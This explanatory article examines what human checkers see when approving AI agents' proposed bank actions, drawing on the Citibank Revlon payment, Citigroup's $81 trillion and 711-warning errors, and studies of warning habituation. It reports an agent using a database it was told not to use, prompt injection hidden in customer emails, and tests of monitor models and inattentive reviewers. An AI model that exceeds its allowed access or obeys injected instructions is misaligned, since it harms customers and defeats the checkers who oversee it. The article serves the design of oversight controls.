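# What a human checker sees when approving an AI agent's proposed bank action

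## Maker-checker approval and the agent's packet

Maker-checker approval is a control in which one person (the maker) prepares a bank transaction and a second (the checker) must approve it before it takes effect. Bankers also call it dual control or the four-eyes principle, and banks use it for payments, refunds, loan drawdowns (where a borrower takes out money under an existing loan agreement) and changes to customer records. Some banks now give the maker's job to an AI agent, which is a language model (a program that generates text) connected to tools for looking up records and submitting transactions. A human still makes the final decision, but relies on information on a screen, most of which the agent may have written.

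### What the second person is for

Every wire transfer needs at least two participants, according to NCUA, the regulator of US credit unions. One person enters or requests the transfer and another verifies and sends it, so that nobody controls the whole process. Wires need this care because payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, are final and irrevocable, according to FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a guide for US bank examiners. A single payment can be as large as $999,999,999.99. The FDIC also has examiners consider whether different people grant access to the system, originate payments and approve them, and whether anyone authorized to send wires holds more than one set of credentials, which could let that person act as both maker and checker.

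Baker Boyer, an American bank, tells its business customers that dual control can help guard against outside criminals, fraud by someone inside the company, and manual mistakes. *Internal Control* (2001), a handbook from the OCC, the regulator of US national banks, lists distraction, carelessness, fatigue, errors in judgement and unclear instructions among the causes of such mistakes. The OCC warns that the people who carry out the controls get tired and confused too.

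The OCC also explains that duties are separated to reduce a person's opportunity to commit and *conceal* fraud or errors. Someone who both moves the money and writes the record of why it moved can easily use that record to hide either one.

### When the maker is an agent

An agent writes both the proposed action and the case for it, which partly undoes the separation between maker and checker. Even without any dishonesty, an agent that misreads a customer's letter can carry the error into both the amount and the paragraph justifying it, so the two match. Human makers can do this too, but a human out of their depth tends to leave traces, such as an empty field or a note that doesn't quite make sense, whereas a language model can write a clear and reasonable paragraph about a transaction it has got wrong.

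In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Jonathan Pelosi of Anthropic says the company trains its Claude models to report uncertainty instead of giving confident but unsupported answers. He also concedes that no AI system can guarantee zero errors. The training helps when the agent detects that the data is ambiguous, but not when it misreads the data without detecting the error.

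Prompt injection gives fraudsters a new method of attack. They hide instructions in a document or web page, and the AI agent that reads it carries them out. *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users' behalf* (Koh and Chee, 2026) reports experts' warnings about this risk in assistants that customers bring themselves, such as Meta's Muse, which the Singapore bank OCBC has blocked from its banking services. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that several of the largest US banks also restrict or block such assistants. With these assistants, the customer gives any approval. Maker-checker applies to the bank's own agents, which submit their work to bank staff. These agents also read customers' emails, and a checker who sees only the agent's summary of an email won't see any instructions hidden in it.

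### Agents at work in banks in 2026

BNY, a US bank that moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, has the arrangement closest to classic maker-checker. The source is a supplier's case study, Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, which PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) dates to May. BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees", each with several agents, a login and a human supervisor. One repairs cross-border payments. It reads a vendor's address, uses a mapping service to determine whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code, and submits the corrected payment for human review. Another reads clients' questions about unsettled transfers, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply, which waits for a manager.

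Payment validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds. Microsoft does not say whether that time includes the human's review of the result. If agents prepare ten times as many proposals in an hour and the bank keeps the same checkers, each proposal gets a tenth of the attention. The OCC had already listed fatigue as a concern before these changes.

Elsewhere, agents mostly draft documents and gather information. At the Singapore bank DBS, they draft credit memos, which assess companies as borrowers, from annual reports, industry research and internal records. Faridi (2026), in *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools To 1,500 Bankers*, reports that DBS extended the agents to roughly 1,500 relationship and credit risk managers after a pilot with 150 staff. The managers remain responsible for refining the drafts, and DBS does not describe the agents as making the credit decision,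 as The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit* notes. Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, has a platform that collects due-diligence data for the managers who open wealthy clients' accounts. According to AsiaOne's *OCBC seeks to speed up wealth client onboarding with agentic AI* (2026), the platform will cut opening times from more than 30 business days to 15. Goldman Sachs plans to use Claude agents in trade accounting and client onboarding, with a human in the loop.

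DBS also limits how many steps one chain of agents may perform and puts checks between the stages. The bank's Nimish Panchmatia told Computer Weekly that the technology "will find the easiest path", which may not be the right one. He gave the example of an agent that can access two databases and is told to use only one, but uses both because it gets the answer faster. He said this had happened elsewhere in the industry, though not at DBS. A checker who looks only at the finished proposal would have no reason to suspect that the agent had used the second database. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, told Daly that auditors of agents must test the whole sequence of actions as well as single steps such as the approval.

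All of this evidence comes from what banks and their suppliers choose to disclose. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating claims of AI adoption with caution because the term has no clear definition. None of these accounts describes an agent proposing a refund or a loan drawdown, and the closest example is BNY's payment repairs.

### The parts of a packet

Suppose a shop owner emails her bank to complain that it has charged her a £15 monthly fee for a year, although it had waived the fee by letter. She wants £180 back. An agent reads the email, looks up the account and proposes a refund of £180. The proposal is wrong because a branch clerk refunded four of the twelve charges in June, so the bank owes her only £120.

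Everything the checker sees about this proposal makes up the approval packet.

| Part | In the £180 refund | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Payload: the exact instruction the bank's system will carry out | Credit £180.00 to the shop's account | The agent fills in the fields |
| Diff: what would change, with values before and after | Balance £412.50 before, £592.50 after | Bank software, if it works from the ledger and the payload; otherwise the agent |
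| Source evidence: the original documents and records | The owner's email and the waiver letter | The customer and bank staff, but the agent may choose what to attach |
| Risk flag: a warning about the proposal | "Refund above £100" | A fixed rule, a separate model or the agent |
| Rationale: the maker's written reasons | A paragraph on the waiver and the twelve charges | The agent |
| Independent data view: data that reaches the checker without passing through the maker | The account's charges and refunds, straight from the ledger | The bank's own systems |

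The rationale calculates the refund as twelve charges at £15 and cites the waiver letter. A checker who opens the email and the letter finds that both are genuine and fit the rationale. The refund is still £60 too high, because the agent chose the documents and did not include the June entry. The letter proves the waiver, since the agent didn't write it, but source evidence can't show that the agent included everything relevant.

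The payload and the diff show what the action will do. A checker who compares the rationale with the payload could catch an error, such as a rationale that gives £180 when the payload gives £1,800, or a payload that names another customer's account. The checker needs to see the real payload and a diff that bank software has computed from the ledger, because a diff written by the agent is only another part of its rationale. Even a good diff shows only that £412.50 will become £592.50, not whether the bank owes the money.

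Some risk flags are much more useful than others. A rule that checks for any earlier refund of the same fee would find the June entry. A rule that flags refunds above £100 would flag this one, but it would also flag many valid refunds and wouldn't show what is wrong. Flags written by the agent would cover only what it detected, so they would omit the June entry, which it missed.

That leaves the independent data view. The ledger is a system of record, meaning that its entry counts as the authoritative fact. If bank software shows the account's entries without going through the agent, the checker sees twelve charges and four refunds. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made a similar point to American Banker, saying that Claude is not the system of record and that a bank can have software compare a settlement amount Claude extracts with the ledger entry. But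 the view is no longer fully independent if the agent supplies the search terms. If it searches only for fee charges, the ledger data will be accurate but the June refunds will be missing again.

Banks also get advice from the firms whose platforms they build on. For example, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning chain, the proposed action, the relevant data sources and the potential consequences. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the action, and that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals. It says fixed rules must decide how risky an action is, because if a language model is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, an attacker's text could sway it towards a low rating. AWS doesn't apply that reasoning to the human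 reviewer, who reads the agent's reasoning chain, and the guidance doesn't require any of the data to arrive by a route outside the agent's control.

### Two approval rates

To know whether its packets work, a bank needs to measure both the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of wrong or forbidden proposals that checkers approve, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of sound proposals they approve. Overreliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation, raises the unsafe approval rate.

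If 50 of 1,000 refund proposals are wrong, a checker who rejects everything has a perfect unsafe approval rate of 0%. But the legitimate approval rate is also 0%, and 950 customers don't get money the bank owes them. A checker who approves everything scores 100% on both. A useful checker might approve 10 of the 50 wrong proposals (20%) and 912 of the 950 sound ones (96%).

Overall accuracy would show almost none of the difference between these checkers, because the one who approves everything is right 950 times in 1,000 and the useful one is right 952 times.

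The unsafe rate is the harder of the two to measure, because somebody has to find out which proposals were wrong, and an error that a checker has approved may never be discovered. BNY's managers watch a live dashboard that includes approval outcomes. According to Microsoft, when reviewers kept sending back some of the payment agent's responses, the team decided that the responses were not wrong and that the reviewers still had habits from the old way of working. That complaint is about the legitimate approval rate, and it may be fair. Microsoft gives no figure for wrong corrections that reviewers approved.

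### When maker and checker share one account

The number of wrong actions a bank carries out is the number of wrong proposals multiplied by the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that checkers approve. Suppose an agent submits 10,000 refunds and 200 are wrong. If checkers check the facts themselves and miss one error in ten, 20 wrong refunds go out, compared with 200 if no one checked.

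The sum assumes that checkers stay good at spotting errors in the cases the maker got wrong. Suppose that half of the 200 errors are like the June refund, where the agent left something out and nothing else on the screen shows it. Even a careful checker who works only from that screen has no grounds for rejecting those 100. They also miss 10 of the other 100, so 110 wrong refunds go out. If all 200 errors are like the June refund, the checker approves all 200. Adding more checkers at the same screen doesn't help much either. In 2020, three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and all three had made the same mistake.

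## Citibank's Revlon payment, 2020

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to pay Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million of interest. It paid the interest but also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early. Three people had handled the transaction in turn, and each believed the $894 million was staying inside the bank.

Banks seldom publish the details of their errors, but these came out in court because Citibank sued the lenders who kept the money. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case in federal court in New York, published his findings in February 2021. The Second Circuit's 2022 appeal ruling, *In Re*, repeats his account of the facts almost word for word, though it overturned his decision that the lenders could keep the money. Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020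 Wire Transfers*.

### A repayment on paper only

Citibank collected Revlon's payments on a $1.8 billion loan from 2016 and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020 five of those lenders, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one. In this kind of exchange, the borrower pays the interest that has built up but not the principal, which the new loan replaces. Revlon chose to pay all of the lenders their interest on the same day because this was easier to administer.

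Citibank handled the loan in a program called Flexcube. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to make the exchange in Flexcube was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff would direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account Citibank uses for bookkeeping entries that move no cash. Once the old loan was recorded as paid off, they could set it up again at a slightly smaller size, without the five lenders.

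The entry in Flexcube therefore described a repayment of $894 million, and only the wash account setting would stop the money from leaving. By default, Flexcube sent every payment out by wire, since nearly all of Citibank's payments through it went to outsiders. To override the default for the principal, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number beside each one. Citibank's manual gave this instruction, with "ALL" in capitals, but the three people on the Revlon transaction believed that the PRINCIPAL box was enough.

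The mistake is understandable because they wanted to redirect the principal, and one of the three boxes was called PRINCIPAL. The names of the other two were certainly less clear, and Park (2022), one of the appeal judges, describes all three as "cryptically named" in a separate opinion, *In re*.

### What the maker, the checker and the approver saw

Citibank used what it called "six-eye" approval, a stricter version of the four-eyes principle that added a final review by an approver after the checker. The maker was Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi and the checker was his manager, Arokia Raj. Both worked for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, but dealt only with Citibank's business. The approver was Vincent Fratta, a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware.

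At about 4 p.m. the team received an instruction to pay the principal to the wash account when it processed the interest. Revlon's money for the interest arrived at 4:54 p.m., and Ravi built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45. Furman reproduced the input screen in his ruling. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes it as showing that the user had directed PRINCIPAL to an internal ledger account and chosen to overwrite the default settlement instruction, but had not selected the FRONT and FUND lines. Anyone who knew the rule in the manual would have recognized the unselected lines as the error, but the entry would have looked correct to anyone who shared Ravi's belief.

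At 5:45 Ravi emailed Raj for approval and wrote that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to a demand deposit account, an ordinary account that allows withdrawals at any time. Raj reviewed the transaction, came to the same conclusion, and emailed Fratta that the principal was set to go to the wash account and the interest was going to the lenders. Fratta replied that it looked good, told him to proceed, and added that the principal was going to the wash account.

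All of these messages repeated the phrase "principal to wash." At 4 p.m. it was an order. Ravi's email used it to explain the entry, and by the time it reached Fratta it read like a report of something already done. Nobody had taken it from Flexcube's calculation of where the money would go, so each message gave the *stated intention* (what the maker wanted the transaction to do) but not the *computed effect* (what the bank's system would do with the entry as it stood).

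Opening the source evidence wouldn't have helped Raj or Fratta much either. Revlon's letter directing Citibank to carry out the exchange and the team's instruction about the wash account were both genuine, and Ravi's note agreed with them. The error was in the payload, which didn't match the note's correct account of what should happen. In the £180 refund, the payload matched the agent's account of the facts, which was wrong.

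The notes may not have changed the outcome. Furman found that all three men held the same false belief about the boxes, so Raj might well have approved the entry without a note from Ravi. But the notes gave each reader a description of the transaction that he already agreed with, and no figure that could have contradicted it.

### A warning without an amount

After Fratta's reply, Raj took the final steps to release the transaction. Flexcube displayed a warning that the account was a wire account and that funds would leave the bank. Raj clicked yes when prompted to continue.

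Raj saw only one warning, whereas a Citigroup trader in 2022 clicked past a list of 711, and his response was reasonable given what he believed. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so even a correct entry would have sent funds out by wire, and Raj had good reason to expect a warning like this one. The warning gave no amount, so he couldn't tell from it whether $7.8 million or more than $900 million was about to be sent. A risk flag that appears for both the right transaction and the wrong one doesn't help the checker tell them apart, even when it is accurate.

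Screenshots of the transaction then showed both the interest and the principal as "paid", and staff took this as confirmation that everything had gone to plan. But the team had entered the transaction as a repayment, so the principal would presumably have been shown as "paid" even if it had moved to the wash account as planned. A status like this confirms that the software has carried out an instruction, but a checker also needs to know which account received the money.

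### The next morning's reconciliation

The team discovered the error the next morning when it reconciled its debits and credits. Reconciliation means comparing records that should agree and investigating any difference. If the principal had stayed inside the bank, the wires to lenders would have totaled about $7.8 million, but they totaled about $901.7 million. Ravi's note did not affect that total, which came from entries the bank's systems made when they moved the money.

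At 9:51 a.m. on the day after he gave the final approval, Fratta wrote "Oh my" in a chat with the checker. He asked whether the money had gone to all the lenders and how much the overpayment was, Banking Dive reported from the trial.

Fratta also told the court that he first blamed a technical failure and accepted only later in the day that people, including him, had caused the error. He began by doubting the software even though the movement of money contradicted what he believed about the settings. A checker who sees a surprising figure before release might also blame the software, but that would matter less, because a checker who thinks the software is broken has good reason not to approve the payment.

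The lenders were in a better position than the checkers to spot the error. Citibank's team drafted a "calculation statement" for each lender showing only the interest due, but the wires that arrived were more than 100 times larger. Each lender could compare the intended payment in its statement with the amount it received, a comparison nobody at Citibank had made before the money went out.

By the time Citibank noticed the mistake, it could only ask for its money back. It began sending recall notices around 2:25 p.m. on August 12. Managers controlling about half of the money agreed to return it, and the rest refused.

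### What a diff would have shown

Suppose that Raj had seen a diff of the money about to leave the bank before he clicked yes.

| | What the team intended | What the entry would do |
|---|---|---|
| Interest wired to lenders | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Principal wired to lenders | $0 | $893.9 million |
| Principal kept inside the bank | $893.9 million | $0 |
| Total leaving the bank | $7.8 million | $901.7 million |

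A checker doesn't have to know what FRONT and FUND mean to see that the last row is wrong. Raj already had access to the payload, since the boxes and account numbers were the instruction Flexcube would carry out. But someone who misunderstands how the system works can misread even an exact payload, and all three men had the same misunderstanding when they looked at the transaction or a description of it.

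For the same reason, the figures in the right-hand column have to come from the part of the bank's software that decides which wires to send, run without sending anything. A simpler diff that took the destination from the PRINCIPAL box would repeat the staff's mistake and show $893.9 million going to the wash account. A diff written by the maker would have the same flaw. Ravi would have put $7.8 million in both columns of the bottom row, and so would an AI agent that believed one box was enough.

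Citibank held other records that could have helped reveal the error. Revlon had sent only enough money to cover the interest, so comparing money in with money out would have shown that Citibank was paying about $894 million from its own funds. The loan agreement also required Revlon to give three business days' written notice of any early repayment, and Citibank then had to tell the lenders promptly. A checker who saw principal leaving the bank could have searched for the notice and found that Revlon had given none. But Raj and Fratta thought that no principal was leaving, so they had no reason to search.

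A limit on the size of a single wire would probably not have caught the error. Citibank sent the money to 315 creditors, an average of less than $3 million each. The total was far too large for a $7.8 million interest payment, but the individual payments may have looked ordinary for a bank that services large loans. A checker who saw a diff listing the payments without their total could also have missed the error.

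### The $81 trillion near miss

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. The Financial Times revealed the error in February 2025, and The Irish Times carried its report as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The payments were soon cleared but remained stuck in the system, so Citi's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

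A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the bank processed the payment at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Citi told Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that its "detective controls" had promptly found an input error between two of its own ledger accounts, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. It did not confirm the amount. Citi also said that a payment of this size could not actually have gone out, which is plausible because no bank has close to $81 trillion to send. The Revlon payment had no such protection because the bank had enough money to cover the error.

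In both cases, people approved an entry that did something different from what they intended, and someone found the error by looking at what had happened to the accounts. The third employee in 2024 didn't need to know about the backup screen or its zeros, because an $81 trillion credit distorts a bank's balances whatever the cause. Fratta, the third person in the Revlon case, had looked at the same transaction as the other two and read their description of it, whereas the third employee in 2024 was looking at different data. That difference explains why the employee caught the error better than the number of people involved does.

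Reconciliation after the fact worked well in 2024 because the money had moved only between Citi's own accounts, so the bank could reverse the entry. For a payment that leaves the bank, the same comparison has to happen before release, and a diff of the computed effect is one way to do it.

The near miss also casts doubt on how much a diff can achieve. In the Revlon case, the warning that Raj saw didn't include an amount. In 2024 the mistake was in the amount field, so the second official may have had the wrong figure on the screen, though the published accounts don't describe what that official saw. If the screen did show $81 trillion, the official missed a sum that Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, puts at more than one and a half times the combined value of all the companies in the S&P 500. In that case, displaying the amount isn't enough, and a bank would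 also need software that compares the new entry with the original $280 and blocks it if the two differ.

Anna Kooi of the accounting firm Wipfli told Lake that two employees missing the error pointed to possible gaps in training, badly set alert thresholds, or complacency about checking. Any of these could be right, but the bank had also given its staff an unfamiliar screen that produced a wrong amount unless they cleared it, much as Flexcube sent the principal out of the bank unless staff ticked three boxes. Both systems made a very large payment when someone missed a step, instead of showing an error message.

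### Human makers and AI makers

Humans prepared these payments, so the cases are only indirect evidence about AI agents. An agent might have avoided both errors. If it had the manual, it could have read the line about the three boxes, and it would be less likely than a tired employee to overlook a row of zeros. Citi responded to the near miss by promising fewer manual processes and more automated controls, which is reasonable for errors like these.

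But an agent can also be wrong about how its software works, and it could repeat the error in every similar transaction it prepares. Ravi, Raj and Fratta shared a misunderstanding about one entry. If an agent handling hundreds of loans had the same misunderstanding, its checkers would receive hundreds of entries with the same error, each with a note stating that the principal was going to the wash account.

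An agent's notes would probably be longer, too. Ravi's explanation to Raj was about a line long, but an agent could correctly describe the exchange of loans, cite Revlon's letter and calculate each lender's interest before making the same false statement about the principal. The correct detail might reassure a checker, or it might give the checker more to test. The Revlon case doesn't show which, because the checkers there already believed the false statement in the note.

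The two cases also can't show how often checkers fail, since they became public because the sums were enormous. According to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, Citi had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Several former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of this size were unusual among US banks, but banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no full public count. The figures also exclude the wrong entries that Citi's checkers rejected, which are needed to calculate an unsafe approval rate.

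## Citigroup's 711 trade warnings, 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm saw a single pop-up listing 711 warnings about one order. The trader had meant to sell $58 million of shares but had entered an order for $444 billion. By the time the trader found the mistake and cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold about $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges.

Two UK regulators fined the firm a combined £61.6 million. Their findings are in the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates financial markets, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Both describe a trader overriding warnings about his or her own order, rather than a checker approving someone else's work. A checker may find it easier to doubt a wrong number that someone else typed. But checkers get the same kinds of flags, and a maker's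 note can give them the same false expectation.

### A check that repeated the mistake

A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling a basket of European shares (a set of shares traded together). One of the desk's tools for building baskets was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system, PTE. PTE accepts a basket's size as either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

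The trader did check the basket's size. One field on the screen normally shows its value, which PTE calculates by multiplying the units by the index price. But the price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. According to the FCA, the trader expected to see this number. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

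The field looked like a computed effect, but without a price it only repeated the trader's input with a minus sign. A diff could fail in the same way if bank software fills a gap in its data with a default value. Showing an error and stopping would be safer.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

PTE had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancels an order that exceeds the limit, and the trader can't override it. A soft block only produces a warning, which the trader can override.

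| Limit | Type | Result on May 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion per stock, or 200 million shares | Hard | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| $50 million per stock | Soft | The trader overrode it |
| 30% of a stock's average daily trading | Soft | The trader overrode it |
| $100 million for the whole basket | Soft | The trader overrode it; the warning gave no total |

Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The pop-up had room for 18 lines, so reading every warning would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. PTE didn't require the trader to do this before choosing "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list.

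The hard blocks removed more than half of the order's value, but PTE processed the remaining orders as usual. A $58 million basket can't contain a $2 billion order, so any one of the 58 blocked orders showed that the whole basket was wrong.

PTE then displayed a box headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which gave the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The total was more than 3,000 times the $58 million the trader intended, but the trader clicked OK. This is strong evidence against relying on a correct total alone. Perhaps someone who has just checked the size and dismissed a long list of warnings treats the next box as a formality. The trader also had to remember the intended amount, because the confirmation table didn't show it beside the total.

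Citigroup had no hard block in London on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added the block in London eleven days after the incident. It also cut the hard limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

These limits prevent the largest losses but still allow serious errors. A basket of $3.9 billion would pass the new total limit even if the trader had meant to sell $58 million. To catch that error, the software would have to compare the order with a separate record of what the trader needed to hedge.

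### Alerts that nobody acted on

The remaining orders went to Citigroup's trading software, which divided them into smaller pieces to sell during the day. The software rejected seven orders and suspended 242 others, worth $163 billion, after they had begun to trade. One control suspended a stock if its price moved past a set limit. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

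The software also produced 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the order. When European share prices fell, the covering desk phoned trading desks and read newswires to find the cause. Its own monitoring screen showed that all 284 alerts were connected to a single desk and trader, but the covering desk did not escalate them.

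A second team used a monitoring system that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, which accounted for most of the money involved. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The trader found the error by chance at 9:07, while using a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The trader expected the desk to have a $1.075 billion position that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, the system showed an $800 million bet on a fall, and it was growing quickly. As in the Revlon case, the error came to light in a record of what the bank had actually done. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

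### What a flag has to say

The only soft warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the 711 lines. Because the price feed was still down, the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" (wave notional is the basket's total value). A trader who had scrolled to the end of the list would have learned that the total was missing, but not that it was too high. When software can't calculate the figure it needs to apply a limit, it should hold the order until someone supplies the figure.

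Years before the 2022 incident, Citigroup's own review of an earlier error had called for ranking alerts by value, according to the PRA. In May 2018, a London desk was supposed to buy and sell the same number of shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Citigroup's monitoring system didn't link the two orders or rank alerts by value, and staff worked through the alerts in sequence. They resubmitted part of the purchase but didn't see the alert about the sale until the closing auction had ended, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

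Ranking the 711 warnings by money at stake would help, but the trader would still have to read them all. Most had the same cause, the wrong number of units, so PTE could have replaced those with a single flag: "This basket sells $444 billion of shares. The desk's warning limit is $100 million. You entered 58 million units at $7,684.40 each." The trader could then check the amount, the limit and the calculation against other records.

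The same approach works for the £180 refund to the shop owner. A warning that reads "The ledger shows four £15 refunds of this fee in June, and this proposal refunds those charges again" identifies the error and shows the checker where to confirm it.

Many approval prompts for AI agents are much less informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. Of the 290 user reports about agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involve prompts that show a command without its effect. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command that runs a script also approves whatever code the script contains. A bank checker who sees only an account number and a transaction code has a similar problem.

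### Getting used to warnings

Even a well-written flag loses some of its effect if people see it too often, which is called habituation. In November 2020, a trader on the London desk closed a pop-up warning that PTE would send some orders with a client's price limit. The warning was accurate. A software change had mistakenly added the limit, which didn't belong there because the firm was trading on its own account. The trader indicated that the desk frequently got this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

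The strongest experimental evidence comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues. They asked students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the students saw a list of what the app could do. Before the study began, the researchers told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and tested them on this rule.

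The 102 students in the final analysis saw 7,248 warnings, fewer than five a day each. Those whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. For students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%.

Students in both groups may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, so this doesn't explain the gap between the groups. About a third of the warnings involved risky apps, which is probably far more than the share of wrong proposals a bank checker sees, and the students had less at stake than a checker does. The experiment can't give a rate for banks, but it shows that people can stop following a rule they know even when they see only a few warnings a day.

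In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people respond to the same pop-up many times and then changed its text. According to Vance and colleagues, the share of people who noticed the change at once fell by a factor of three when the pop-up had been shown more often. Varying a flag's appearance may get a checker to look at it again, but the checker still won't see an amount that the flag leaves out. A bank would probably gain more by removing flags that checkers nearly always dismiss correctly.

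Reviewers of AI agents' work show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents over seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Some of the extra trust may have been justified, since the agents may have improved during that time and the study did not directly measure code quality. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts.

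### What a 93% approval rate proves

Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask users before running commands or changing files. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

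They may be, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98. A reviewer who approves 93 could have rejected both harmful requests and five harmless ones, or approved both harmful requests and rejected seven harmless ones. The unsafe approval rate would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the legitimate approval rate would barely differ, at about 95% and 93%.

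Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests people don't approve everything by reflex. But a user can reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous requests users miss.

Measuring that requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been people who clicked faster from the start. And Anthropic ran the test to support a feature that replaces most of these prompts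 with an automated check.

### Who should raise the flag

An agent can usefully flag what it finds unclear, such as a waiver letter with no date, but it can't flag a risk it missed, such as the June refunds. A checker who took the lack of flags as reassurance would be worse off than one who never expected any.

Fixed rules don't depend on what the agent noticed, but someone has to think of them first and apply them everywhere they're needed. Citigroup used a hard limit on baskets in New York for nine years without extending it to London. A bank could write a rule for duplicate refunds today and still have none for the next kind of error.

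If the people who approve actions also set the rules, they may let through actions that nobody requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask", in effect a soft block, for 114 of 140 rules. The agent in the simulation also tried actions that nobody had requested, and 148 of these went ahead under the participants' rules, including 133 that participants had personally approved. A bank should therefore decide in advance which actions are never acceptable, such as a drawdown above the loan's limit, and block them before they reach a checker.

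A separate model can catch some risks that no rule covers. Claude Code's automated check uses one that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the data it has read. This model can't always distinguish details the agent looked up from those it invented. A similar model in a bank would see a £180 refund and the customer's complaint, but it would need its own access to the ledger to find the June refunds.

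Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the model to a bad decision. When Anthropic put back both the explanations and the data the agent had read, the model did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users had authorized. Bank checkers usually get the agent's explanation with the proposal, and AWS recommends showing it to them.

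## Experiments on persuasive explanations

Anthropic hid an AI agent's explanations from a model that checks the agent's commands. Researchers have tested how explanations affect people, mostly by comparing people who read an explanation with people who see only the answer or the evidence behind it. In most of these experiments, a fluent explanation leads people to accept more answers, including more wrong ones. The main exceptions are tasks where people can check the answer quickly.

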